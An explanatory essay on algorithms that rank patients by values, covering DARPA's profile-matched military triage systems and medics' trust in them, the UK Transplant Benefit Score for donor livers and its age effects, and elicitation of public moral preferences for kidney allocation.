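Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues give an example in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*. An army medic has two patients after an attack on a remote base. Patient A is a soldier from the medic's unit with substantial internal injuries, and Patient B is an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. The rules of engagement require medics to treat Americans and others neutrally. The medic's target for "ingroup bias", an earlier name for much the same thing as affiliation focus, is 90 out of 100. The language model rates treating A at 100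 and treating B at 0. The distances are therefore

A: |100 − 90| = 10

B: |0 − 90| = 90

and the system treats the medic's fellow soldier. The same kind of language model without a profile, which the researchers call the baseline, picked the enemy and cited the rules of engagement.

With two attributes, one can outweigh the other. Suppose that Patient C belongs to the medic's unit but caused the accident that injured both men, while Patient D comes from another unit and did nothing wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, treating C scores 1 for affiliation and 0 for merit, and treating D scores 0 and 1. The calculation does not include how badly either man is hurt. For a medic with an affiliation focus of 0.7 and a merit focus of 0.4, the distance to C is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50 and the distance to D is √(0.7² + 0.6²) = 0.92, so the system treats C. If the medic's merit focus were 0.8, the distances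 would be 0.85 and 0.73, and the system would treat D.

The distance rule can also exaggerate a medic's tendencies. When the two options score 100 and 0, every target above 50 leads to the same choice. A medic with a target of 60 leans only slightly towards her own unit, but her system would choose her own unit every time such a pair came up. Cohn and colleagues found a related problem with single-number targets. Even decisions written to match a target perfectly scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 for alignment. They switched to describing each person by a probability distribution, which records how much the person's choices vary as well as where they centre.

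Changing the profile requires no retraining. One test in *Steerable Pluralism* used everyday moral questions instead of triage. Its six attributes, with seven possible levels each, gave 7⁶ = 117,649 profiles, and the same model ratings of the options applied to all of them.

This design gives a partly faithful explanation. Anyone with the scores and the profile can recompute the distances and see why the system picked one option over another. But the scores come from a language model, and its written reasons may not describe how it arrived at them.

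### Do medics trust a system that shares their priorities?

Cohn and colleagues first showed the decisions of several AI systems to 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found no significant link between how closely a system matched a person and how much that person trusted it. For the next study, they simplified the scenarios and added a standard score for the severity of each patient's injuries. This time, people put more trust in systems that shared their view on saving the most lives, and were more willing to delegate to them. Sharing their view on quality of life made no consistent difference.

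That contrast disappeared when the researchers recalculated the profiles with a new scoring method, after which agreement on either attribute predicted trust. The first method may have measured attitudes to quality of life badly. But the researchers adopted the new method after seeing the first results, so the new finding is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been. If the contrast is real, it would suggest that a medic could work with someone who cared less about patients' later quality of life, but not with someone who cared less about the number of survivors.

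The evaluation with the four attributes gave a clearer result. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analysed the answers of 64. They measured each person's attributes, then showed them decisions by a system set close to their profile, a system set far from it and a baseline system with no profile. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

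Closer alignment went with higher trust. The correlation was r = .22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and r = .23 when they matched on several, both statistically significant. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the differences in trust ratings. The rest came from other factors, which could include how trusting a person is in general or what they thought of a particular decision.

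When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the small correlation, because a medic who rates one system 4.0 and the other 3.9 adds almost nothing to the correlation but still picks the first if she has to choose. People also use rating scales differently, which makes ratings harder to compare between people but matters less when each person compares two systems. The 85 per cent is good evidence that medics noticed the difference and preferred the system that decided more as they did. But participants couldn't choose to keep the decision themselves, so we don't know how many would have handed it over at all.

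People's trust in a decision-maker may depend more on whether it agrees with them than on whether it explains itself. Smith and colleagues gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, then showed them a decision-maker that had made either the same choice as they had in a similar case or the opposite one. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Some participants saw explanations by default, some could open them with a button and some got none. Those who got none had 0.64 times the odds of a higher rating compared with those who had the button, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

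The researchers conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the system, but their estimates lean slightly the other way. Removing the explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among people who disagreed with the decision and by 0.64 × 1.41 = 0.90 among those who agreed. Neither the difference between the two groups nor the overall effect of explanations was statistically significant, so the study leaves open whether a truthful explanation can win over someone who would have chosen differently.

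### The British trials

Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The attributes overlapped with the American ones. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists merit focus, affiliation focus, and patients' likely quality and quantity of life. Participants made decisions at a desk and then in virtual reality, with simulated mass casualties. They then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

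There is a sound scientific reason to hide from participants that a decision-maker is software, because their strong opinions about machines could mask the effect of shared priorities. The American studies that Cohn and colleagues describe also kept participants from knowing whether a decision-maker was human. But a medic who delegates to a supposed colleague has not agreed to delegate to software. Smith and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on how this knowledge affects people's choices. In one, people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions, partly because machines cannot feel. In another, people were readier to delegate to an AI because it has no interests of its own. An army that used such a system would have to tell its medics that it was software, so researchers would need to repeat the trials with that information before anyone could predict how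 medics would behave.

No results from the British trials appear to be public. In its March 2026 announcement, Dstl described what it hoped to learn, and in April Langford reported in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that the analysis was still under way. Pathfinder International mentions "early findings" that closer alignment could increase confidence in delegating. Dstl's announcement contains no such findings, only the expectation that greater confidence would let medics treat more people faster.

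### Trust and correct triage

These studies measure whether medics trust a system and would delegate to it. They do not show that it saves more lives, and they could not test whether it picks the right patient more often, because the researchers chose dilemmas without a correct answer.

Real triage mixes dilemmas with ordinary medical questions. Suppose a medic faces 100 pairs of patients over a campaign and must decide whom to treat first in each. In 90 pairs the injuries make the answer clear, and in the other ten good medics disagree. One system shares the medic's priorities in all ten disputed pairs but misreads injuries and gets 72 of the 90 clear pairs right. A second system matches her in five of the disputed pairs and gets 86 of the clear ones right. By her own standards, the first system makes 82 good decisions and the second makes 91. If an experiment shows her only the disputed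 pairs, she will prefer the first system.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* formalizes the general point that a rational person deciding whether to delegate should weigh a system's values together with its accuracy and its "reach", meaning the actions available to it. Trusting a system with every problem would require nearly perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its knowledge.

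*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) did measure correctness in triage, testing models on civilian emergencies. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, identified only 42 per cent of the emergencies and referred 8 per cent of the non-emergency cases. The paper interprets this as a strong preference for saving resources over safety, and recommends stating such preferences openly and testing models against them. A medic's profile on In the Moment's four attributes would not reveal this kind of problem.

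According to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024), the programme aims to use an alignment score to establish "appropriate trust". Agreement on values is a reasonable part of that, and Keswani and colleagues find that people want an AI that reasons as they would. But trust is appropriate only if the system also assesses injuries well. A medic who recognises her own priorities in its choices may check its diagnoses less carefully, which would make automation bias worse.

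### The rule of medical urgency

The law already addresses some of these dilemmas. Article 12 of *1949 Geneva Convention I*, the treaty on wounded and sick soldiers, allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds that nationality gives no priority, and its guidance rules out any distinction between "friend or foe". Customary law contains the same principle, which *Wounded and sick persons*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, describes as a ban on distinctions "on any grounds other than medical ones".

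The case of the soldier and the enemy shows that a system that copies a medic's affiliation focus can break this rule. The program chose the soldier because he belonged to the medic's unit. Treating him first may have been medically right, since internal injuries can kill quickly, but the program would have chosen him even with a lesser wound if the language model had given the options the same scores.

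Merit focus causes the same difficulty. In another illustration by Adams and colleagues, a man has set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen, while one of his victims has moderate bleeding from the arm. The baseline treats the bomber because his wound is more urgent. The system with a high target for moral judgement treats the victim because the bomber intentionally hurt people. Many medics might be tempted to do the same, but the law forbids it.

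Dstl describes its scenarios as having no "correct" answer, and its questions about affiliation involve patients with comparable injuries. If two patients are equally urgent, a medic can treat the nearer one or toss a coin, but even then the law doesn't let her choose by which side they are on. The other two attributes in the American evaluation raise fewer legal problems. A medic has to weigh her own safety against her patients' needs, and no formula settles how she should divide her time between searching for the wounded and caring for them.

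DARPA's researchers can fairly reply that a study of how medics decide has to record their biases as well as their virtues. That justifies the measurements, but not a working system that acts on them. A medic who favours her own unit affects only the patients she reaches, but an army could copy her profile to every field hospital. Dstl itself imagines the principles of one experienced medic guiding many practitioners.

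Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases. For example, a system adapted to a medic who cares a great deal about quality of life might give disabled patients lower priority. They want military doctrine and ethics to limit how far a system may adapt to its user.

Setting the affiliation target to zero would not be enough. In the example of the soldier and the enemy, the distances would then be 100 for the soldier and 0 for the enemy, so the system would treat the enemy first, however badly the soldier was hurt. A lawful design would leave affiliation and merit out of the profile, rank patients by medical urgency, and use the medic's other priorities only where urgency did not settle the choice. Medics might trust such a system less, because it would lack some of what they recognise as their own judgement, but the evaluation did not test this.

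The scoring method makes violations easier to find. A human medic who favours her own unit may never admit it, even to herself. Kitware's system records a target of 90 for ingroup bias and lists closer group affiliation as the reason for treating the soldier, so an investigator could identify the unlawful ground at once. The record would help the enemy soldier only if someone outside the unit read it and could act on it.

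### Where the second phase stands

In 2023, DARPA planned to begin with small military units and move on to mass casualties in a second phase. That phase began in April 2025 and also included cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. In cybersecurity, a system has to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping services running. For example, disconnecting an infected server protects the data but cuts off everyone who relies on the server. Kitware is testing automated defenders in simulated networks and describes the aim as "human-off-the-loop" delegation.

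The second phase also requires systems to match several attributes at once, and it has a more ambitious numerical goal, which Kitware describes in two ways. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the goal is to raise the preference for aligned systems over baselines from 60 to 85 per cent. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), it is to raise the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 per cent. McVay and colleagues' result meets the first goal for triage. Their study did not test the second, because participants had to pick one of two systems.

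DARPA now describes the programme as research on aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans, and still lists willingness to delegate as the outcome it wants to understand. The published evaluations all used simulated casualties. McVay and colleagues suggest the technology could one day serve as an emergency back-up for medics or as an advocate for patients, bringing their priorities about treatment and daily life into medical decisions. For the second use, researchers would have to measure the patient's values instead of the medic's.

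## Who gets a donor liver in the United Kingdom

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list for a liver transplant in the United Kingdom, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). There are not enough donated livers for all of them, so a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score now ranks most adult candidates. It predicts how long each patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, subtracts the prediction for the same patient without a transplant, and puts the patient with the largest difference first.

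NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the score on 20 March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. The score is a statistical survival model fitted to the records of earlier patients, with no neural network or language model. Transplant specialists chose one set of priorities for the whole country, whereas DARPA's triage systems use the priorities of a single medic.

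### Need, utility and benefit

The designers considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a charity, has explained to patients. Ranking by need gives the liver to the person who would die soonest without it. Ranking by utility gives it to the person who would live longest with it. Ranking by benefit combines these two goals by giving it to the person whose life it would extend the most.

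Suppose three patients are waiting, and doctors can predict how many of the next 1,826 days (five years) each would live. These figures are invented.

| Patient | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| B | 300 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,700 | 700 |

Need puts A first, then B, then C. Utility reverses that order. Benefit puts B first and A second, with C last.

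Each goal has drawbacks. The Trust points out that need is easy to understand, that most national schemes use it, and that doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility gains the most years of life from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die waiting. It also depends on predicting survival after a transplant, which doctors find difficult. Allocating by benefit is a compromise, but the sickest can still be passed over, and it is the hardest of the three to check against results.

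The example also shows why the goals can't be compared by looking at a single liver. If B gets this liver, A will probably die before another arrives, whereas B could have waited most of a year. The designers therefore had to follow a whole waiting list over time.

In November 2013 a working group began to look for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe the work in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built one model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant. Using patients whose data had not been used to build the models, they simulated who would have received a liver under need, utility and benefit.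 Benefit gave the best results, and the working group recommended it in November 2014.

The result depended on what the group had set out to maximise. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review article, notes that British policy judges a scheme by survival from registration rather than from transplant. This favours the sick, because a scheme judged only on transplanted patients could improve its figures by letting the frailest die on the list. But both of the group's measures count only whether people are alive, so a patient who spends three years too ill to leave the sofa scores the same as one who spends three years at work.

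### From blood tests to a score

The score has a simple outer formula:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both terms cover only five years. The program calculates them from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The facts about the patient include age, type of liver disease, kidney function, blood sodium and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of tumours. Those about the donor include age, diabetes and cause of death, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

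The two survival predictions come from Cox models, a standard tool of medical statistics. A Cox model assumes that

risk of death at time t = baseline risk at time t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are the facts about the patient and the b's are weights estimated from past records. If having a certain condition carried a weight of 0.7, it would roughly double the risk of death at every moment, since e^0.7 is about 2. The program turns the risk into a curve showing the patient's chance of still being alive on each future day, and adding up those chances over five years gives the expected number of days.

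The original model of survival after a transplant used data from 3,484 operations between 2006 and 2012, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper. Survival without a transplant was harder to estimate, even with 4,827 registrations. Doctors had generally given livers to those in greatest need, so the sickest patients tended to receive a transplant and leave the waiting list just before they would have died. This made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

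They also had to decide what counted as an end to survival. The waiting-list model treats removal from the list for becoming too ill the same as death, so "days without a transplant" means days until death or removal. Few people wait longer than two years, so the records contain little about the last three of the five years the score covers. For an update of the model, a working group agreed to use a simulated survival curve, estimated with the help of other registries.

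These decisions affected which patients came first on the list. The group had met because some patients, especially those with liver cancer, were receiving few offers. It ran 14 simulations with different records and baseline years and compared, among other main results, how often a cancer patient came top of the list. The group judged the models by its view of which patients ought to be getting livers as well as by the accuracy of their predictions.

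The updated score took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, after a discussion among the scheme's overseers, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant. The specialists can override the data when they dislike a result, so they are partly responsible for the ranking.

### How much the score decides

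Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, followed by several small groups, including children with a rare liver cancer. The score is used only after these groups, and only for livers from donors who died by brain-death criteria. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

People with "variant syndromes", which cause serious suffering without necessarily raising the risk of death, have their own list, ordered by waiting time. For each liver that reaches this stage, the computer chooses a list at random, with a 90 per cent chance of the main list and a 10 per cent chance of the variant one. The 10 per cent matches the variant patients' share of new registrations. A score that counts only survival would be poorly suited to ranking someone whose main symptom is unbearable itching,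 and choosing the list at random avoids having to weigh suffering against survival.

On the main list, the program calculates scores in days to five decimal places, so it can rank one patient above another over a difference of less than a second of predicted life. The British scheme therefore almost never needs a tie-break, unlike New York's ventilator tiers, but its predictions are nowhere near accurate enough to justify that precision.

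Surgeons can refuse a liver for the patient named in the offer, but they can't accept it and give it to someone else on their list. They refuse often. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that one patient received 34 offers in the scheme's first seven and a half years. The scheme is decision support when a surgeon accepts or refuses a liver, but choosing who gets the next offer is closer to delegation. Over the same period, about 2,400 of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors used livers offered by score to named patients.

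### Why older patients come first

In 2024, researchers examined how the score treats age. To calculate what it would predict, they combined synthetic data with the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. Both groups had a median of 56 on UKELD, the British scale of liver disease severity, and the American and continental European scales also showed no difference.

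Yet the median score was 1,317 in the older group and 706 in the younger group, so the older patients' predicted benefit was nearly double. The median predictions behind those scores were as follows.

| Age group | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,336 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 712 |

The differences don't quite match the median scores, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians.

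Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which is 598 days longer for the younger patients (861 − 263). Predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days. The score was designed to balance need against survival after a transplant, but the difference between these two groups' scores almost entirely reflects estimated need, and that estimate depends heavily on age.

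An older patient with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could still reach a score that was likely to bring an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, to reach such a score. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise by age.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the prediction is right. If a 65-year-old would die much sooner without a transplant than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, even a scheme that ranked by need alone should put the 65-year-old first. There is some evidence that the prediction is right. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients and death rates evened out across ages, which suggests that older patients had been dying more often before.

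But the researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list records might have made the predictions less accurate. For example, if doctors used to give young patients transplants just in time to save them, the records would contain few deaths among the young, and the model would underestimate their risk of dying without a transplant. The statistical correction helps only to the extent that the recorded facts explain which patients the doctors chose. Older patients may also become too frail for surgery sooner, and the model would count their removal from the list as a death.

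### The decades after the fifth year

Better data on the waiting list would not solve the separate problem of the five-year limit. Both age groups are predicted to live for about 87 per cent of the five years after a transplant, so neither can score much higher on that part of the formula. A 30-year-old might live for decades with a new liver, but the formula counts only the first five years.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live two and a half years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 62-year-old would live nine months without one and 15 years with one. Over a lifetime, the transplant would give the younger patient 35 − 2.5 = 32.5 extra years and the older patient 15 − 0.75 = 14.25. With the five-year limit, the older patient has the larger gain, at 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 years compared with 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for the younger patient.

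Raising the limit to ten years would not change the order. Both patients would still be alive at the end of it, so each would gain five more years and the older one would keep the lead of 1.75 years. In this example, the younger patient would overtake the older one only with a limit of nearly 17 years. Making the score reflect a young person's later life would require a much longer limit than the next round of data is likely to allow, or some other way of adding those years.

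PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patients' groups, says the designers chose the five-year limit because they lacked longer-term data when they set the scheme up. The limit can also be defended on the moral ground that a patient of 62 has as strong a claim to the next five years as a patient of 30. Counting every future year would push most older patients towards the back of the queue. But any limit, whether five years or 20, favours some patients, so the choice needs a justification other than the shortage of data.

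### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years (p < 0.0001). Survival from the day of joining the list improved (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant did not worsen. The last finding matters because a scheme that gives livers to sicker people could easily reduce deaths on the waiting list but increase deaths after the operation.

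The longer record is more mixed, with substantial improvement in good years and none in the worst. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for the list within a year of joining it. Since then, the figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent depending on the year they joined, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring report of October 2025. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and 9 to 14 per cent after it. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

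The pandemic explains part of the variation. NHS Blood and Transplant stopped tying offers to named patients between March and July 2020, and several hospitals closed for transplants the following winter. The real-world comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the score, because the new scheme made two changes on the same day. Until 2018, each liver went first to a centre in the donor's region, which chose the patient it thought most in need. The new scheme replaced the regions with a single national list and the doctors' estimate of need with a formula. National sharing alone might have saved lives by letting a liver in Birmingham reach a dying patient in Newcastle, though the simulations do suggest that ranking by benefit helps.

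### Patients ask what the weights are

One stated aim of the scheme was to make the offering of livers more transparent. In 2018, everyone on the list was due to receive a letter about the new system, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* by PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis. Doctors often diagnose this bile duct disease in patients in their twenties or thirties.

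Seven years later, the seven patients' groups, including PSC Support, still found the weight of each factor "not clear". In a statement in April 2025, they asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for NHS Blood and Transplant to present it in a way that patients could understand. They warned that patients might otherwise lose trust in their doctors, and that false rumours about disadvantaged groups could spread. They also wanted a review of the weight given to age, and a score that took account of quality of life while waiting. One patient waited more than three years for a transplant, received it at 39, and was too ill to work by the second year of the wait. Others reported suicidal thoughts. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, and they did not ask for the scheme to be abolished.

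The 2021 methods paper contains tables of the weights, but they can mislead readers. For patients without cancer, the original waiting-list model gives age a hazard ratio of 0.85, which on its own would mean that the risk of death falls with age. The study of Scottish patients found that the score predicts a higher risk for older patients. The methods paper warns against interpreting a factor's ratio alone if the factor also enters the model in combination with others, and few patients could work out the combined effect by hand.

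The weights and the method for combining them would explain to a patient why someone else ranked higher for a liver. Independent researchers would need to test the prediction about age to find out whether it is sound. Neither the formula nor the tests would show that five more years of life is the right thing to maximise. That choice needs its own justification, and patients have as much standing as statisticians to judge it.

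### The review and its recommendations

NHS Blood and Transplant put that question to patients in its review of the scheme. Through the British Liver Trust, it explained need, utility and benefit, with reasons for and against each, and invited people on the waiting list, liver recipients and their families to answer a survey. It then presented draft recommendations at two online meetings on 23 September 2025, one for charities and one for patients and the public, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025).

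PSC Support responded six days later with *NLOS*, which describes the draft in detail. The reviewers recommended a score based on need, which they defined more broadly than the risk of death to include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. They also recommended that age no longer enter the score as an unadjusted variable. They wanted a simpler design, a tool people could use to calculate priority scores, and a way for patients to appeal against their priority. Patients with cancer or variant syndromes would join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

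Moving from benefit to need would not by itself help younger patients. If the reviewers dropped survival after a transplant but kept the present waiting-list model, the typical older patient in the Scottish figures would still come first, with a predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant against 861 for the typical younger patient. The recommendation to remove age is the one that could close that gap. The two groups would be level if they were ranked by UKELD alone. But if the present model is right about how soon older patients die, more of them will die waiting once age is removed, so the new scheme's monitors should report deaths by age from the start.

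Including quality of life would address the patients' most personal complaint, but the reviewers acknowledged that nobody has a validated way to measure it for this purpose. Someone would also have to decide how many months of severe itching or exhaustion should count as much as a given risk of death. The present scheme avoids that comparison by using a random draw, but a single score would require it for every patient.

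The right of appeal would also be new. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing panel, but that panel considers whether patients outside the usual criteria may join the waiting list, and doesn't hear complaints from people already on the list about their place in the order. PSC Support argues that an appeal can work only if patients can see and understand their scores, which is a good reason to provide the calculator first.

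The review is complete. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a liver doctor, was one of the researchers who showed how strongly the score favours older patients. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review.

The old score still appears to be in use. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant's public description of the system, says that livers are matched to patients using the Transplant Benefit Score, and so does the research paper *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In its response to the draft, the charity PSC Support complained that NHS Blood and Transplant had left agreed changes to the scheme unmade for more than five years, and asked it to complete them before or alongside the redesign.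 Until the new system has been shown to work, the charity also wants doctors to remain free to choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because this freedom has given them some scope to shorten the wait for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis.

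## Learning people's moral preferences about kidneys

Specialists decided that the British liver score should maximise years of life, and patients were asked about that goal only years later. A score's designers could instead ask people first, using preference elicitation. Respondents make or rate choices, and a computer uses their answers to calculate how heavily they weigh each consideration. Much of the research concerns kidneys, and the American transplant network used a form of the method to plan a new ranking of kidney patients.

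### From choices to weights

A typical question describes two patients and asks which of them should get the only available kidney. The standard model supposes that respondents add up points for each patient, and that the wider the gap between the totals, the more reliably they choose the patient with more. For patients A and B,

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

d = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

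where the a's and b's are facts about the two patients and the w's are the respondent's weights. When d is zero, the respondent is equally likely to pick either patient. Here is an invented respondent facing an invented pair.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Years on the waiting list | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0.15 | −0.60 |
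| Dependents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The points add up to d = 0.40, so the model predicts that this respondent will choose A with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60 per cent.

The computer searches for the weights that make a respondent's answers most probable. If she picks the patient with one dependent in 62 per cent of pairs that are otherwise equal, the weight on a dependent is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. With a weight of 0.10 on each extra year of life, one dependent counts as much as five extra years (0.50 / 0.10), a trade-off she may never have considered and might not accept if told about it.

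In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) built preferences learned this way into an allocation algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors aren't a match, and an algorithm looks for the best set of swaps. The researchers first asked people which facts about a patient ought to count. They then had people choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and used those choices to score each type of patient. The algorithm used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps that would give kidneys to the same number of patients. In simulations, the scores changed which types of patient got kidneys, but their exact values made little difference as long as the ranking of the types stayed the same.

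The researchers therefore limited how much the respondents' values could affect the result, and did not ask them whether one more transplant should always outweigh everything else.

### Answers that change

The method assumes that people have settled preferences to discover. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking the same people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, respondents changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard.

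This limits how accurate any model can be. If a respondent departs from her usual answer in 15 per cent of repeats, no model given only the two patients' details can predict more than 85 per cent of her answers to that question. If a survey asks each question only once, researchers also can't tell whether she gave her usual answer.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. During the interviews, four changed their minds about whether some fact should count. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some of them said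 that more information might change their decision.

A respondent may change her answer by mistake or because she has thought harder. Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers reduces the effect of mistakes. But if she has found a better reason, averaging mixes the view she now holds with one she has given up.

### Rules that a weighted sum can't represent

The interviews also showed people reasoning in ways that don't fit the formula. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent would be enormous suffering whether there was one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which they had been told was how long patients on dialysis live on average.

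No choice of weights can reproduce the first of these rules. The formula uses only the difference between two patients, so it must give the same number of points when one patient has one dependent and the other has none as when one has two and the other has one. This participant would give points in the first case but not in the second.

Other participants ranked the facts instead of adding them up. One looked first at years of life gained and turned to dependents only if the years were close. That sounds sensible, but it can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients are waiting:

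- A would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- B would gain 16 years and has one dependent.
- C would gain 12 years and has two dependents.

B beats A, because the years are close and B has a dependent. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because eight years is not close. A committee that followed this rule could choose between any two of the patients and still not know whom to put first. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle like this, because it gives each patient a single total. The weighted sum misdescribes how this participant thinks, but a hospital can use it to run a waiting list.

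*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models meant to keep more of people's reasoning. The models apply a rule learned from the respondent's choices to each fact, then combine the results. For the participant who cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, such a rule could turn the number into a yes or no. These models predicted people's kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier ones, and a reader can still follow how they work. Accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model has found the respondent's actual rule, since two different rules can give the same answer for most pairs of patients.

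Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways but not how common each way is. Keswani and colleagues also doubt that rules are a complete answer, because covering every moral situation might take too many rules to manage.

### An exercise with 431 participants

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing organs in the United States, sorts kidney patients into classes and ranks everyone in a higher class ahead of everyone in a lower one. The network has been planning to replace the classes with a composite allocation score, which adds up points for every consideration. It asked people how much each consideration should count, and Larkin (2022) reported the results in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*.

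From 27 January to 23 March 2022, participants compared eight considerations two at a time, for a total of 28 pairs. Each consideration appeared as a short patient profile, such as a medically urgent patient who could no longer get dialysis, or one a short drive from the donor's hospital. Participants said which of the two should have priority and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance).

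The technique is called the analytic hierarchy process. If someone rates urgency three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time twice as important as nearness, then urgency should be six times as important as nearness. The weights for urgency, waiting time and nearness are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 67, 22 and 11 per cent. When a participant's answers are inconsistent, the method finds a compromise. Giving these ratings is harder for people than making a plain choice. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of weighting the facts, but they could say only which mattered more, not exactly how much.

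The average preferences in the 28 comparisons form a single order, with medical urgency first and nearness last. After urgency came patients who are biologically hard to match, then children and people who had once donated an organ, with opinion split between those two. Expected survival after the transplant was next, followed by waiting time and by patients who need a kidney after a liver transplant.

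Of the 431 participants, 65 per cent worked in transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were patients or their family members, and about 1 per cent came from the general public or elsewhere. Most of the patient and family group had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Larkin warned the committee that this was "not a public opinion survey" and that the overall result leaned towards the views of hospital staff.

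The report therefore included a second calculation that gave each of six groups equal weight. One member of the smallest group then counted dozens of times as much as one hospital employee, and a handful of people determined a sixth of the result. In the first calculation, the groups with the most participants dominated. Choosing between the two calculations means deciding whose values should count, which can't be settled from the participants' answers.

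### From the public's answers to the committee's weights

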